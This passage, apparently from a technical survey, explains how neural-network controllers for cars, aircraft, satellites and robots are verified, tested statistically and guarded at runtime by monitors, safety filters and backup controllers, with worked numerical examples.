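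Its theorem guarantees safety for all time if the estimated set always contains the true state and the barrier condition holds everywhere. Neither premise is fully established. The set contains the true state with 95% confidence for each state taken alone, and the researchers warn that this isn't a guarantee for a whole trajectory. If misses were independent, the chance that the set would miss the true state at least once in 100 readings would be over 99%. Training checks the barrier condition only at sampled states.

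Sun, Yang and Mitra (2023), in *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications*, tested a related idea on a real quadcopter. An inverse perception contract turns a reading into a set that should contain the true value. They trained a small neural network to return this set as an ellipsoid, using 5,000 measurements of a landing pad's position. The training penalized ellipsoids that missed the true position. It also penalized large ellipsoids, because one that filled the room would always contain the true position but would be useless.

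The quadcopter had to switch off its motors inside a target box 10 centimetres wide and 5 centimetres high. It measured the pad's position with its camera and landed only if the whole ellipsoid fitted into a box of this size. Otherwise it flew closer, stopping at the edge of the ellipsoid, and measured again. It succeeded in all ten test flights, while a version that accepted every reading failed in nine of ten.

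If the ellipsoid contains the pad's true position, the motors provably stop in the right place. Whether the ellipsoid contains that position is a statistical question. A theorem bounds the error rate, but the bound loosens as the number of network parameters grows relative to the number of measurements. This network had about twice as many parameters as measurements, so the theorem probably gives little assurance here and the test results matter more.

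Those results held only for the camera settings used in training. The main source of error was a delay between the camera images and the system that tracked the quadcopter. With the original one-image buffer, the ellipsoid missed the true position in 0.19% of measurements. The researchers then delayed the images further by lengthening the buffer to five, a software change that kept the same camera and room, and misses rose to 11.05%. The 0.19% can't be treated as exact, since each test had about 300 measurements and a single miss would be 0.33%, but the increase is still large.

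### Replacing the camera with an image generator

A contract limits the readings without modelling the images that produced them. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2021) instead puts a model of the camera into the loop. The model comes from a generative adversarial network, or GAN, in which a generator produces images, a second network learns to tell them from real ones, and each improves by competing with the other. The generator receives the two state variables and two extra numbers, called latents, which represent anything else that changes the image. Together, the generator and the controller form a single network that computes a steering angle from these four numbers, and existing tools can analyse it.

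The controller steers a light aircraft along a runway at 5 metres per second. A perception network estimates the aircraft's distance p from the centre line and its heading error θ from a greyscale image of 8 by 16 pixels, and a fixed rule sets the steering angle to −0.74p − 0.44θ. Katz and colleagues trained an image generator on 10,000 images from a flight simulator. They divided the states into 16,384 cells and computed the smallest and largest possible steering angle in each. They proved that an aircraft starting anywhere on the runway with a heading error within 10 degrees reaches a small region near the centre within 16 seconds and stays there.

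This proof covers all the images that the generator can produce, but no others. The training images all came from one 200-metre stretch of runway, and the researchers left other weather and times of day for future work. They also excluded the outer part of the latents' range, where the generator often produced faulty images. To measure how well the generator covers reality, they found the generated image closest to each training image. This check can reveal missing runway markings, but it uses only images that the generator was trained on.

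*Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024) tightened the analysis by treating several rounds of generator, controller and aircraft as one calculation. It also introduced a harder problem, in which a car must stop before reaching an obstacle. The car starts up to 60 metres away at up to 30 metres per second. Its controller acts 20 times a second and estimates the distance from 32-by-32-pixel images. The method left 38% of the starting states unresolved for greyscale images, and the paper reported no result for colour images at this control rate.

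Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) report the latest results in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*. For greyscale images, they kept the earlier GAN and improved the verification. Their procedure first searches each cell of starting distances and speeds for a crash, then tries forward analysis with increasingly fine splitting, and finally works backwards from the crash states. The last step accounted for 3,774 of the 6,536 cells that they proved safe. For colour images, they also replaced the GAN. The table gives the results for 10,000 cells.

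| Images | Generator | Method | GPU-hours | Safe | Unsafe | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greyscale | GAN | *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* | 374 | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 |
| Greyscale | GAN | Akinwande and colleagues | 1,043 | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 |
| Colour | World model | Akinwande and colleagues | 550 | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 |

The large number of unsafe cells is weak evidence against the controller, because most of them cover starting states from which no controller could stop in time. The model limits deceleration to about 7.9 m/s², so a car at 30 metres per second needs 57 metres to stop, and these impossible starts make up roughly 32% of the starting range. Of the unresolved colour cells, 1,822 were still waiting for analysis, and the researchers estimate that completing it would take about 3,600 GPU-hours in total.

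The world model is an image generator whose latents represent physical conditions such as lighting. Engineers can therefore state the range of conditions a proof covers, whereas the latents of a GAN have no clear meaning. The colour version has about 29,000 parameters, compared with 3.86 million for the GAN it replaces, and its images are closer to the simulator's. A deterministic world model, such as the one in *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025), is easier to analyse but produces only one image for each state, so it can't represent a change in the weather.

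Better perception can be harder to verify. On a budget of about ten GPU-hours, Akinwande and colleagues proved 120 cells safe with a small convolutional network, whose average distance error was 0.38 metres. A much larger network with attention, a mechanism that relates distant parts of an image, had an error of 0.17 metres, but the same budget was enough for only ten cells. An engineer who chose a perception network because it was easier to verify could therefore end up with a less accurate car. The colour results in the table use a convolutional network in place of the benchmark's original attention network.

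As with the runway, the proofs apply to the generated images. No theorem relates the world model's images to those from a real camera, and its training images came from a driving simulator. The proofs would not cover a real car that met fog outside the modelled range or a kind of obstacle absent from the generator's training data.

### Proving safety for a sample of starting states

Checking every cell is expensive, so Ma, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees*, check a random sample of starting states. For each one, a verifier tries to prove that the vehicle stays in its lane for K steps under every image that the generator could produce. If V of N starting states pass, then with a confidence of 1 − δ:

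P(safe for K steps) ≥ V/N − √(ln(2/δ) / 2N)

The study used 2,000 starting states. At 95% confidence, the last term is about 0.03, so even a perfect score guarantees a probability of only 97%. Reaching 99.9% with this formula would take about 1.8 million starting states. A formula designed for perfect scores would need only about 3,000, but it would give a weaker result if any states failed.

The controllers in this work are end-to-end networks that turn an image into a steering command. Training starts from a network that already drives well and adds a penalty for wide bounds on the vehicle's future position. It also returns more often to the starting states that are hardest to verify, and gradually increases K. The guaranteed probabilities were considerably higher than for three earlier methods of safe learning, and driving performance stayed about the same. The tests covered simulated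 taxiing, simulated lane following, and lane following with a one-tenth-scale car in a model city.

The guarantee is statistical for the starting states and absolute for the generated images. It also assumes that every real image lies within a small distance ε of some generated image. Ma and colleagues argue that enough training data and a rich enough generator make this reasonable, but they don't prove it. For the model city, they adapted a generator using only 400 labelled photographs. The images are again greyscale with 8 by 16 pixels, too coarse to show a pedestrian at any distance. A different mix of starting states would invalidate the probability, and an unfamiliar scene would invalidate the assumption about images.

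### Are modular or end-to-end designs easier to assure?

In a modular design, the perception module passes an estimate of the state to a separate controller. This lets engineers prove what they can about the controller and test the rest. Luo and Liu point out that methods for controllers with structured inputs apply whether or not a perception module supplies those inputs. The division also makes larger perception networks manageable. Hsieh and colleagues could use images of 393,216 numbers each in the LaneNet study, compared with 3,072 in the colour braking problem, because they only had to run the network, without computing bounds through it.

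A fixed interface has practical advantages too. Sun, Yang and Mitra argue that any perception module and any controller design method can work together if both use the same kind of contract. They expressed their contract relative to the camera, so it remains usable if the camera's mounting angle changes. After a failure, engineers can also see whether the estimate or the action was wrong.

One argument for end-to-end designs is that only the behaviour of the whole vehicle has to be safe, so a requirement on the estimate can reject a system that works. Suppose the perception module in the running example always reports 2x. At x = 1 its error is 1, well above the general limit of 0.57, yet the closed loop is x⁺ = −0.2x + w, which settles faster than with perfect readings. An analysis of the whole loop would accept this system. A contract that depends on the state would too, but engineers would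 first have to think of the right one. An end-to-end network can also use details that a short list of estimates leaves out, and it can be trained directly for good driving.

Image generators weaken the common objection that nobody can describe the images an end-to-end design may receive, because the generator supplies a set of them. Once a tool has combined the generator, network and plant, the analysis is much the same whether the network estimates the state explicitly, like the runway controller, or doesn't, like the controllers of Ma and colleagues.

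These methods are still far from covering the end-to-end systems that companies want to put on the road. The public evidence for those systems consists mainly of benchmarks. Akinwande and colleagues cite work by Ward and colleagues on two-armed robots as evidence that failures found in a world model also occur in reality. That makes world models useful for finding faults, but a search that finds none doesn't prove that a robot is safe.

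For cameras with realistic resolution, modular designs are currently easier to assure, because engineers can at least prove the control half and measure how often perception meets its contract. This advantage is smaller if that rate is only 90%, or if nobody knows how it changes in bad weather. For tiny images and simple tasks, end-to-end networks can already have similarly strong guarantees. Modular designs also need less re-verification when a manufacturer replaces the camera. Engineers have to restart the perception tests, as the quadcopter's longer image buffer shows, but the controller's proof remains valid as long as the new perception module meets the old contract. With an end-to-end network, they have to repeat the whole analysis.

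## What can be shown when the model of the plant is wrong or missing?

The proofs for the running example assume that an uncontrolled offset grows by a factor of 1.2 at each step. If the true factor is different, the proofs are still mathematically correct, but they don't apply to the real plant. If the true factor is 1.6, the loop under u = −0.7x becomes x⁺ = 0.9x + w, and the smallest invariant interval grows from |x| ≤ 0.2 to |x| ≤ 1. If it is 1.75, the loop becomes x⁺ = 1.05x + w, so offsets grow by 5% per step and the plant drifts away.

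### Proofs for a range of models

The proof that |x| ≤ 1 is invariant already holds for every growth factor from 1.2 to 1.6. Engineers who know only that the factor lies in this range can also choose a controller for the whole range. With u = −1.4x, the closed-loop coefficient lies between −0.2 and 0.2, and |x| ≤ 0.125 is invariant for every plant in the range.

The range has to come from measurements. If an offset of 1 becomes 1.27 after one step without control, and the disturbance is at most 0.1 in either direction, the factor is between 1.17 and 1.37. If an offset of 0.1 becomes 0.17, the factor could be anywhere from 0.7 to 2.7. Large offsets give a narrower range, but they are the ones engineers least want to produce on a dangerous plant.

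*Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* applies this idea to nonlinear plants. It assumes that engineers can list the functions in the plant's equations but don't know their coefficients. For a pendulum, the list might contain the sine of the angle, the rotation speed and the torque. Enough varied samples determine the coefficients if the measurements are exact. When they are noisy, many sets of coefficients fit the data, so the method trains the controller and a Lyapunov function to satisfy the stability condition for all of them. The list can include irrelevant functions. But if it omits a real effect, such as bearing friction, the stability proof may not cover the true plant, however much data the engineers collect.

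### Stability conditions from measured trajectories

Another option is to work directly from measurements, without a model. *Data-Driven Stable Neural Feedback Loop Design* (Xiong, Wang and colleagues, 2024) does this for linear plants, where any weighted sum of recorded steps is another step the plant could take.

Suppose an engineer records two steps of the running example without disturbance. From x = 1, the plant moves to 1.2 with u = 0 and to 0.2 with u = −1. At x = 1, the controller u = −0.7x would apply −0.7, which is 0.3 times the first action plus 0.7 times the second. The next state must therefore be 0.3 × 1.2 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.5. This gives the closed loop without working out the factor 1.2. *Imitation Learning with Stability and Safety Guarantees* (2022) gives a matrix condition for stability that assumes a known linear plant. Xiong and colleagues replace the plant's equations in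 that condition with such combinations of recorded steps, then train the network to satisfy the result.

The recorded actions have to vary enough. If the engineer records the plant only while u = −0.7x is running, every record fits x⁺ = 0.5x, which would also describe a plant that settles by itself and doesn't respond to its actuator. For a plant with n state variables and m actions, a recording needs at least (m + 1)n + m steps. The simulated car in the study has four state variables and one steering angle, so nine steps can be enough, which is less than a fifth of a second at the study's sampling interval of 0.02 seconds.

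Such a short recording works only if the data contain no noise, as Xiong and colleagues assume. With disturbances of up to 0.1, the two measurements from x = 1 put the loop's coefficient between 0.4 and 0.6. If the engineer instead starts from x = 0.1 and applies actions of 0 and −0.1, the coefficient could be anywhere from −0.5 to 1.5, so the data can't show whether the loop is stable. Xiong and colleagues leave noise and nonlinear plants to future work.

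They compared their method with the one from 2022, which needs the car's equations, by training a network with each to copy the same MPC. The new method had a lower average copying loss (0.128 against 0.150) and a slightly larger certified region in seven of ten runs. This is weak evidence that data are better than a model. Exact data and exact equations describe the same linear plant, so the difference probably comes from the optimisation. The method can also repair an existing network. Adjusting an unstable controller took 0.7 seconds, while training a new one took over half an hour. The theorem requires the network and the data to satisfy an equation exactly, but training stops once the mismatch is small, so the finished network should get a separate check.

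### Barrier certificates from samples

*Formally Verified Neural Network Control Barrier Certificates for Unknown Systems* (Anand and Zamani, 2023) requires a limit on how quickly the plant's next state can change with its current state and action, but the plant needn't be linear. Suppose that in the running example, the next state changes by at most 1 for each unit change in the current state. An engineer tests states 0.2 apart, without disturbance, and finds that every next state is within 0.5 of the target. Every untested state is within 0.1 of a tested one, so its next state is within 0.6 of the target.

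Anand and Zamani train a controller and a barrier function together until the barrier conditions hold at every sample with enough margin:

L·ε + η ≤ 0

Here every state lies within ε of a sample, L limits how fast the conditions can change between samples, and −η is the margin at the samples. Their example is a simulated pendulum that starts within 12 degrees of upright and must stay within 30. With ε = 0.00016 and L = 4.64, the margin has to be at least 0.00074, and training reached 0.00076. (They give L as 4.2, but their formula yields 4.64. The condition holds with either.)

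A square grid this fine has about 48 million points. Testing a real pendulum for one time step of 0.01 seconds at each point would take more than five days, even if someone could place it in each state instantly. The method therefore seems better suited to a simulator whose equations are hidden than to a physical machine.

The limit on the plant's behaviour is an assumption too. Anand and Zamani treat it as known and suggest estimating it from data if it isn't, but a certificate based on an estimate is only as reliable as that estimate. A machine that hits a mechanical stop between two samples can change its motion far more abruptly than the samples show. The survey *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (2026) covers other methods that combine grids with such limits, and one that transfers a safety guarantee from one system to a related one.

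### What "with 95% confidence" covers

Random sampling avoids the grid but gives a weaker guarantee. If a controller fails in a fraction ε of runs, the chance of no failures in N independent runs is (1 − ε)ᴺ. For ε = 0.001, this chance drops below 5% at 2,995 runs. After 2,995 runs without a failure, an engineer can therefore state with 95% confidence that the controller fails in at most 0.1% of runs.

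The 95% means that a controller failing more than 0.1% of the time would pass such a test less than 5% of the time. It is not the probability that the next run will be safe or that this particular controller is safe. If a team tests 20 controllers that all fail slightly too often, about one will pass by luck.

The guarantee also covers only runs like those in the sample, with the same length and the same mix of starting states, disturbances and plants. If the simulator uses a growth factor of 1.2, runs without a failure are not evidence about a plant with a factor of 1.75. Even within the sampled conditions, a controller could fail every time from 0.05% of the starting states without contradicting the guarantee. For the second car controller of Prebet and colleagues, 1,000 emergency-stop runs without a crash put an upper bound of 0.3% on the crash rate for that mix of runs, but not on the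 rate for the states that the formal check flagged.

The required number of runs rises in proportion to the strictness of the target:

| Failure probability per run | Flawless runs needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| One in a million | 3 million |
| One in a billion | 3 billion |

The last row corresponds to the aviation target of fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, if each run is a one-hour flight. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying day and night would need about 340 years to collect three billion hours. A thousand computers that each simulate flight 1,000 times faster than real time could do it in about four months, but the result would be established only for the simulator. If the simulator leaves out a dangerous condition that occurs once in a million hours, the simulated flights can't reveal it.

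A proof covers every case within its assumptions, but someone still has to show that real disturbances and plants stay within those assumptions almost all the time. The advantage of a proof is that engineers can often study a physical quantity, such as gust strength, separately and with decades of data.

### Training on the failures that tests find

*Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment* (Curcio, Cao and Caccamo, 2026) builds statistical testing into training. The method begins with a small region of starting states, derived from a linear approximation of the plant. It trains a network on scenarios from this region, each with its own starting state and disturbances, and then tests the network on new random scenarios. If the network fails, the method adds the failures to the training scenarios and trains again. If the network passes,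 the method enlarges the region. The final guarantee is an upper bound on the probability that a run of fixed length breaks a safety limit or collects less than a stated reward. Because such a procedure can test many versions of a network, each test needs a stricter threshold to keep the overall confidence at 95%.

The tested region had 6.1 times the volume of a mathematically certified one for a cart and pole, and 224 times the volume for a quadrotor. The second ratio is much larger mainly because volume grows quickly with the number of state variables. If the quadrotor has the usual 12, both tested regions are about 1.6 times as wide in each direction as the certified ones. The guarantee for a tested region allows a small share of failures, while the guarantee for a certified region allows none under its model.

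Curcio and colleagues then ran the controllers on a real cart and pole and a real quadrotor, including under strong disturbances, where they did better than the alternatives. Networks from late in training, which had larger tested regions, also worked better on the hardware than early ones. The size of the region is therefore a useful sign of readiness, but the stated probability applies only to the simulated scenarios.

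### Searching for failures

Random tests can miss failures that require an unlucky sequence of events. In the running example with a growth factor of 1.65, the loop is x⁺ = 0.95x + w. If every disturbance is +0.1, a plant that starts at its target passes 1 after 14 steps. If the disturbances vary randomly between −0.1 and 0.1, they mostly cancel out, and the plant would typically take many millions of steps to pass 1.

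Falsification tools search for the sequence that causes a violation. A common method, simulated annealing, starts with a random sequence and changes it slightly. The tool runs the system again and scores how close the new trajectory comes to a violation. It keeps changes that bring the trajectory closer, and occasionally keeps one that doesn't, so that the search can escape a local optimum. In the example, every change towards +0.1 raises the plant's peak, so the score leads the search to the failure.

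Shi, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Safety Violations of AI-Enabled Control Systems*, address two weaknesses of this approach. The first is that each run can be slow, because a neural controller can take 4 to 50 times as long to execute as a linear one. Their tool, Synthify, therefore replaces the network during the search with a short program made of one or a few linear controllers that imitate it. The second is that a tool testing several requirements, such as keeping a car within 2 metres of the centre line and within 90 degrees of the road's direction, may keep finding violations of the one that is easiest to violate. Synthify usually picks the requirement that looks most promising, but sometimes picks one at random.

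On eight control systems, Synthify's success rate was 83.5% higher than that of PSY-TaLiRo, an established tool, with the same number of attempts. It also found a first violation 12.8 times faster. Because the linear program only approximates the network, an engineer still has to replay each violation with the real controller to confirm it.

Falsification can also be used when there is no plant model. *Optimal Control-Based Falsification of Learnt Dynamics via Neural ODEs and Symbolic Regression* (2026) describes a method that trains a neural network on experimental data to model the plant's motion, then turns the result into an explicit formula. An optimiser uses the formula to search for a violation, and an experiment on the real system shows whether it occurs there too. A poor model can waste experiments or miss failures, but it can't produce a false alarm, because a violation counts only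 if it occurs on the real system.

### Where the limits go when a network replaces a controller

Many engineers use Simulink to build controllers from graphical blocks and test them. A saturation block, for instance, caps a signal at a maximum value. Yusuf and Gaaloul (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Architectural Shift from Traditional to AI-Enabled Simulink Controllers*, compared the blocks in 31 traditional and 31 AI-enabled controllers. Blocks of the kind that enforce limits appeared in 32% of the traditional controllers and 13% of the AI-enabled ones. Yusuf and Gaaloul conclude that safety limits are moving out of the visible design and into training, for example as reward penalties, which can't enforce a hard limit.

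The numbers support a narrower conclusion. All 23 controllers trained by deep reinforcement learning lacked such blocks, but they share one standard template, so they are closer to one design than to 23. Half of the other eight AI-enabled controllers had them. None of the six traditional MPC controllers had them, presumably because MPC handles limits inside its optimisation. The study also left out blocks outside the controller, where an engineer might have placed a limit, and it compared designs without testing their safety. Its practical lesson is that anyone who swaps a network into an existing design should check which limits the old blocks enforced and what enforces them now.

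### From the verified model to the machine

Even a good plant model can leave out parts of the machine around the plant. Delay is a common example. Suppose the controller in the running example acts on the previous reading instead of the current one:

x⁺ = 1.2x − 0.7x_prev + w

The loop is still stable, but disturbances of up to 0.1 can now push the plant about 0.6 from its target, compared with 0.2 before. With a delay of two steps, the loop diverges. With the controller u = −1.4x, which suited the whole range of growth factors, the loop diverges with a delay of just one step, so robustness to one kind of error does not guarantee robustness to another.

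Computers also round numbers, and engineers often round a network's weights and outputs coarsely so that the network fits on a small chip. Rounding the running example's actions to the nearest 0.1 has the same harmless effect as a copying error of up to 0.05. But rounding can invalidate a proof with a thin margin. The pendulum certificate of Anand and Zamani has a margin of about 0.00002. Its actions range from −10 to 10, and storing them as 8-bit numbers would cause errors of up to 0.04. According to the certificate's constants, such an error can change the barrier function by almost 0.0008. The pendulum might well remain safe, but the proof would no longer cover it. Verifiers can make rounding errors too, so a result that holds by a tiny margin is worth checking again with exact arithmetic.

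Actuators weaken with age, and in the running example the interval |x| ≤ 1 stays invariant until the actuator has lost about 57% of its strength. That margin also has to cover any error in the model. A growth factor of 1.5 is acceptable by itself, as is a 20% weaker actuator, but together they give x⁺ = 0.94x + w, and the state can drift as far as 1.67. Testing each change separately would miss this, so the proof or the tests should combine them.

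Developers who train a network in a simulator often vary the simulated masses, friction and delays to prepare it for differences between the simulator and the real machine. Curcio and colleagues warn that very wide variation can include situations that no controller can handle, which makes training less stable and the controller worse. A range based on measurements of the real machine is better than the widest possible range.

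### Controllers that keep learning

A proof for a neural controller applies to one set of weights, so if the network keeps learning after deployment, each update produces an unverified controller. The simplest solution is to freeze the weights and release each update only after verifying it. Verification took 70 seconds for the car controller of Teuber and colleagues, which is fast enough for nightly updates but not for a network that learns at every step.

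Engineers can instead prove safety for every controller that the learning could produce. If the running example's controller has the form u = −kx and the growth factor is between 1.2 and 1.6, the interval |x| ≤ 1 is invariant for any k from 0.7 to 2.1. The controller can change k within this range at every step because the same safe set works for every value.

Switching between versions of a learning controller can destabilize the plant even when each version is stable on its own, so checking them separately isn't enough. The stable loop x⁺ = 0.5x + 2y, y⁺ = 0.5y from the discussion of Lyapunov functions has a mirror image, x⁺ = 0.5x, y⁺ = 2x + 0.5y, which is also stable. If a controller alternates between the two, a plant that starts at x = 0 and y = 1 reaches x = 1 and y = 4.25 after two steps, and it keeps moving away. A controller that learns quickly therefore needs a certificate that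 holds for all its versions, or else its updates must be far enough apart for the plant to settle.

Learning from normal operation is also difficult because a controller that works well produces little information about the plant. Under u = −0.7x, the running example's records also fit a plant that needs no control. A learner rewarded for saving energy could therefore learn to stop acting, and offsets would grow again. To avoid this, it has to vary its actions deliberately from time to time, and the safety proof has to cover those experiments too.

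## Can a monitor and a backup controller stand in for a proof?

A network that keeps learning, or is too large to verify, can still control a machine if something else checks its actions while the machine runs. Engineers call this runtime assurance. Braking would have prevented all 538 crashes that Prebet and colleagues' first car network had with normal drivers, and a monitor that tested each action against the proved envelope could have ordered the car to brake.

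### The Simplex architecture

The best-known design for runtime assurance is the Simplex architecture. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), its original purpose was to let engineers test complex new controllers on safety-critical systems and update controllers during operation. It has three parts:

- a high-performance controller, such as a neural network, that needs no proof of safety
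- a simple safe controller that engineers can verify
- a monitor that decides which of the two controls the plant

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) explains that the safe controller only has to keep the plant safe or return it to safety. It doesn't have to do the network's job. For instance, a network might drive a car through a city with a backup that can only brake.

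In the running example, the backup can be u = −0.7x, which keeps the plant within 1 of its target. The monitor accepts any action inside the control envelope, which leaves room for a disturbance of 0.1:

−0.9 ≤ 1.2x + u ≤ 0.9

At x = 0.9, the action must lie between −1.98 and −0.18. If the network outputs 0, the monitor rejects it and the backup applies −0.63, which moves x to 0.45, plus or minus the disturbance.

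The safety argument has two cases. If the monitor accepts an action, the next state is within 1 of the target, and if the backup acts, the next state is within 0.6. Neither case depends on how the network works, so the argument covers any network, including one whose weights change at every step.

Teuber and colleagues would check a network against the same kind of envelope before deployment. Their check has to cover every state, so it takes far more computation than the monitor, which tests only the current state. But the monitor finds the network's mistakes only when they happen.

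### Switching in time

The monitor has to switch while the backup can still recover. Suppose the actuator can push by at most 0.2 per step, but the monitor still uses the inequality above. At x = 0.5, the monitor accepts an action of 0, because the next state is at most 0.7. But if the state reaches 0.7 and the worst disturbance continues, x passes 1 on the sixth step, even if the backup pushes fully at every step.

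With this actuator, the largest interval the monitor can protect is |x| ≤ 0.5, so it must require 1.2x + u to lie between −0.4 and 0.4. At x = 0.5, only the actuator's full push of −0.2 meets this requirement. The original backup would command −0.35 there, so engineers also need a gentler backup, such as u = −0.4x.

The monitor must switch to the backup controller early enough to allow for delays. A car travelling at 30 metres per second needs about 56 metres to stop if it brakes at 8 m/s². If the monitor checks every tenth of a second and the brakes take half a second to respond, the car can travel another 18 metres before it starts to slow. The monitor must therefore switch at least 74 metres before a stationary obstacle.

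For more complicated plants, the monitor can compute reachable sets while the machine runs to check that the backup could still take over safely. This check needs only one small starting set around the current state, whereas a proof before deployment may need millions to cover everyday operation. The backup is also much easier to analyse than the network. But the monitor has to finish within a control period, and several competition tools needed minutes for a single task.

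No general switching rule exists, and *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* notes that engineers have to design a rule for each system.

### Filters and shields

Simplex replaces the whole action, even if a small correction would do. A safety filter instead looks for the safe action closest to the proposed one:

minimise (u − u_network)², subject to u being safe in the current state

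At x = 0.9 in the running example, the filter changes a proposed 0 to −0.18, and the plant ends up at 0.9 instead of 0.45, give or take the disturbance. A proposed −0.5 is already safe, so the filter leaves it unchanged. With several actuators, a barrier function usually supplies the safety condition. The search is then typically a quadratic program, a kind of optimisation that computers can solve quickly at each step, as Singletary and colleagues explain.

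The barrier condition can also limit how quickly the plant approaches the boundary. If the filter lets the plant cover at most half the remaining distance to the limit in one step, it starts to change a proposed input of 0 at x = 0.57, compared with 0.75 for the basic filter. Earlier corrections are gentler, but they give the network less freedom.

If a controller chooses from a finite set of actions, a shield can remove the unsafe ones beforehand. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) describes shields as monitoring or correcting unsafe actions to enforce safety rules written in temporal logic. If the actions in the running example are −1, 0 and 1, the shield removes 0 and 1 at x = 0.9, so the network has to apply −1.

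A shield must also prevent the plant from reaching states where no safe action is left. If the available actions are −2, 0 and 2, none of them is safe at x = 0.9. Even −2 takes the plant to −0.92, and a disturbance can then push it past −1. Designers have to find such states in advance and block the actions that lead to them. The rule that stops VerticalCAS from reversing its advice more than once similarly removes some advisories based on what the pilot has already heard.

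### Protecting a fighter jet

The set of states from which an aircraft's backup controller can recover is difficult to write down. Singletary and colleagues avoid this by simulating the backup manoeuvre from the current state. If the simulated aircraft stays within its limits and reaches a condition known to be safe, the current state is safe too. The smallest margin during the simulation, h, measures how close the aircraft is to a state from which the backup cannot recover.

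Their filter, Guardrails, blends the pilot's command with the backup's:

u = (1 − λ)·u_pilot + λ·u_backup, where λ = e^(−β·h)

β sets how late the filter intervenes. When β·h is 3, the backup contributes about 5% of the command. When it is 0.7, the backup contributes about half, and when h reaches zero, the backup takes over completely. The blend changes the command more than necessary, but it avoids calculating how h varies with every state variable, which takes a lot of computation for an aircraft.

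The backup manoeuvre is a level 180-degree turn. At speed v and bank angle φ, the turn has a radius of v²/(g·tan φ), where g is the acceleration of gravity. At 200 metres per second and a bank of 60 degrees, the radius is about 2.4 kilometres. A jet flying straight at a boundary must start the manoeuvre at least that far away, plus the distance it covers while rolling into the turn.

In September 2024, a human pilot flew 14 tests of Guardrails on the X-62, a modified F-16, and tried to break the limits. The jet never crossed the geofence or left the permitted altitude range. It sometimes exceeded the 4 g acceleration limit by a fraction of a g, because the real actuators behave in a more complicated way than those in the model. The model also treats the jet as a point mass and ignores wind.

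A hostile pilot is a good substitute for a faulty network in one respect, because the filter doesn't depend on where a proposed action comes from. But a network can fail in ways a pilot wouldn't, such as by jumping between extreme commands several times a second.

### Learned controllers in orbit and in the air

Between 2006 and 2008, NASA flew a neural network that adapted during flight. *Neural Network-based Control Systems with Application to Flight Control* (2026) reports that the project revealed problems such as unpredictable behaviour in unexpected flight and fault conditions. Recent projects have usually trained the network on the ground and put a simple guard around it.

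On the InnoCube satellite, a separate program called the Safety Cage guarded the network that controlled the reaction wheels. Djebko and colleagues designed it to compare telemetry with fixed limits. If the satellite exceeds its rotation limit of 20 degrees per second, for example, the program turns off the controller and stops all commands to the actuators. InnoCube can safely tumble for a while because the solar panels on its long sides still produce more power than it uses.

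Other limits act before a fault develops. The software caps two wheels at 1,500 revolutions per minute and the third at 700. The masses and wheel sizes in the paper imply that, with these caps, a satellite starting at rest could reach about 12 degrees per second on two axes and 24 on the third. The cap alone is therefore not enough on the third axis, so the rotation monitor is needed there.

The Safety Cage never intervened in the tests from October to December 2025, which lasted at most 15 minutes each. In one session, the network reached its target to within one degree in all seven manoeuvres, while the conventional controller did so in three of seven. In another, the network succeeded in all six manoeuvres and the conventional controller in two. The network also coped with wheels that failed to respond for up to 20 seconds after being switched on, although its training had not included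 this fault. But even if these 13 manoeuvres were a random sample, they would only show with 95% confidence that the Safety Cage is needed in fewer than about 21% of manoeuvres.

A monitor and backup controller intervened during APIARY, an experiment on the International Space Station (Chapin, Stewart and colleagues, 2025). A neural network steered Astrobee, a cube-shaped robot about 30 centimetres wide that flies inside the station using electric fans. On 27 May 2025, the network commanded the robot's force and torque for about seven minutes and attempted eight manoeuvres. During the first docking attempt, the position error exceeded a preset threshold, and the software automatically switched to Astrobee's standard controller, which held the robot in place. A human operator then started a second attempt, which succeeded.

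Simplex worked as intended here, but the network did not improve accuracy. In simulations and ground tests, the robot drifted more under the network than under the standard controller, though it still met its criteria for success. Chapin and colleagues wanted to show that a network trained in simulation could fly the robot at all.

In 2026, the US defence research agency DARPA announced flights in which an AI agent controls a converted F-16 while a pilot in the cockpit monitors it and can flip a switch to return to human control (DARPA, 2026). *AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts* (Ryan, 2026) reports that in April an AI agent on the X-62 completed 27 intercepts of another aircraft in eight flights, using live data from an infrared sensor. A parallel programme tested safety rules meant to keep an autonomous aircraft within its operator's limits. Neither DARPA nor Ryan reports how often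 a pilot or a safety rule intervened, so it is hard to judge how much the flights depended on them.

### When the state estimate is wrong

A guard that receives a wrong state can approve a dangerous action. Suppose the plant in the running example is at 0.9 but the perception module reports 0.6. The filter then accepts an action of 0, and the plant can move to 1.18.

If engineers know the largest possible error, the filter can allow for it. With errors of up to 0.1, the filter changes a proposed 0 at a reading of 0.9 to −0.3 instead of −0.18. This restores the guarantee only if the error bound is correct, which nobody can fully prove for a camera.

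The Astrobee incident may be an example of this weakness. Chapin and colleagues can't determine why the docking failed, but they suspect the robot misjudged its position because of the station's movement. The standard controller uses the same position estimate as the network. Holding still was safe this time, but if the estimate had been drifting quickly, the backup could have driven the robot into a wall.

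### Plants without a safe fallback

A satellite that can tumble and a robot that can hover are unusually easy to protect because they have a safe state to fall back on. A car can't safely stop in the fast lane of a motorway, and an aircraft can't stop in flight. Rueß and Burton add that handing control to a person often won't work either, because a system such as emergency braking has to act faster than a person can.

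They accept that a conventionally built monitor and switch effectively remove the network from the safety-critical path. But they think this suits only a small class of systems, in which learning adds some capabilities to an otherwise ordinary automated machine. A system that must handle unfamiliar situations on its own needs a backup that can handle them too, and that backup may be as hard to verify as the network.

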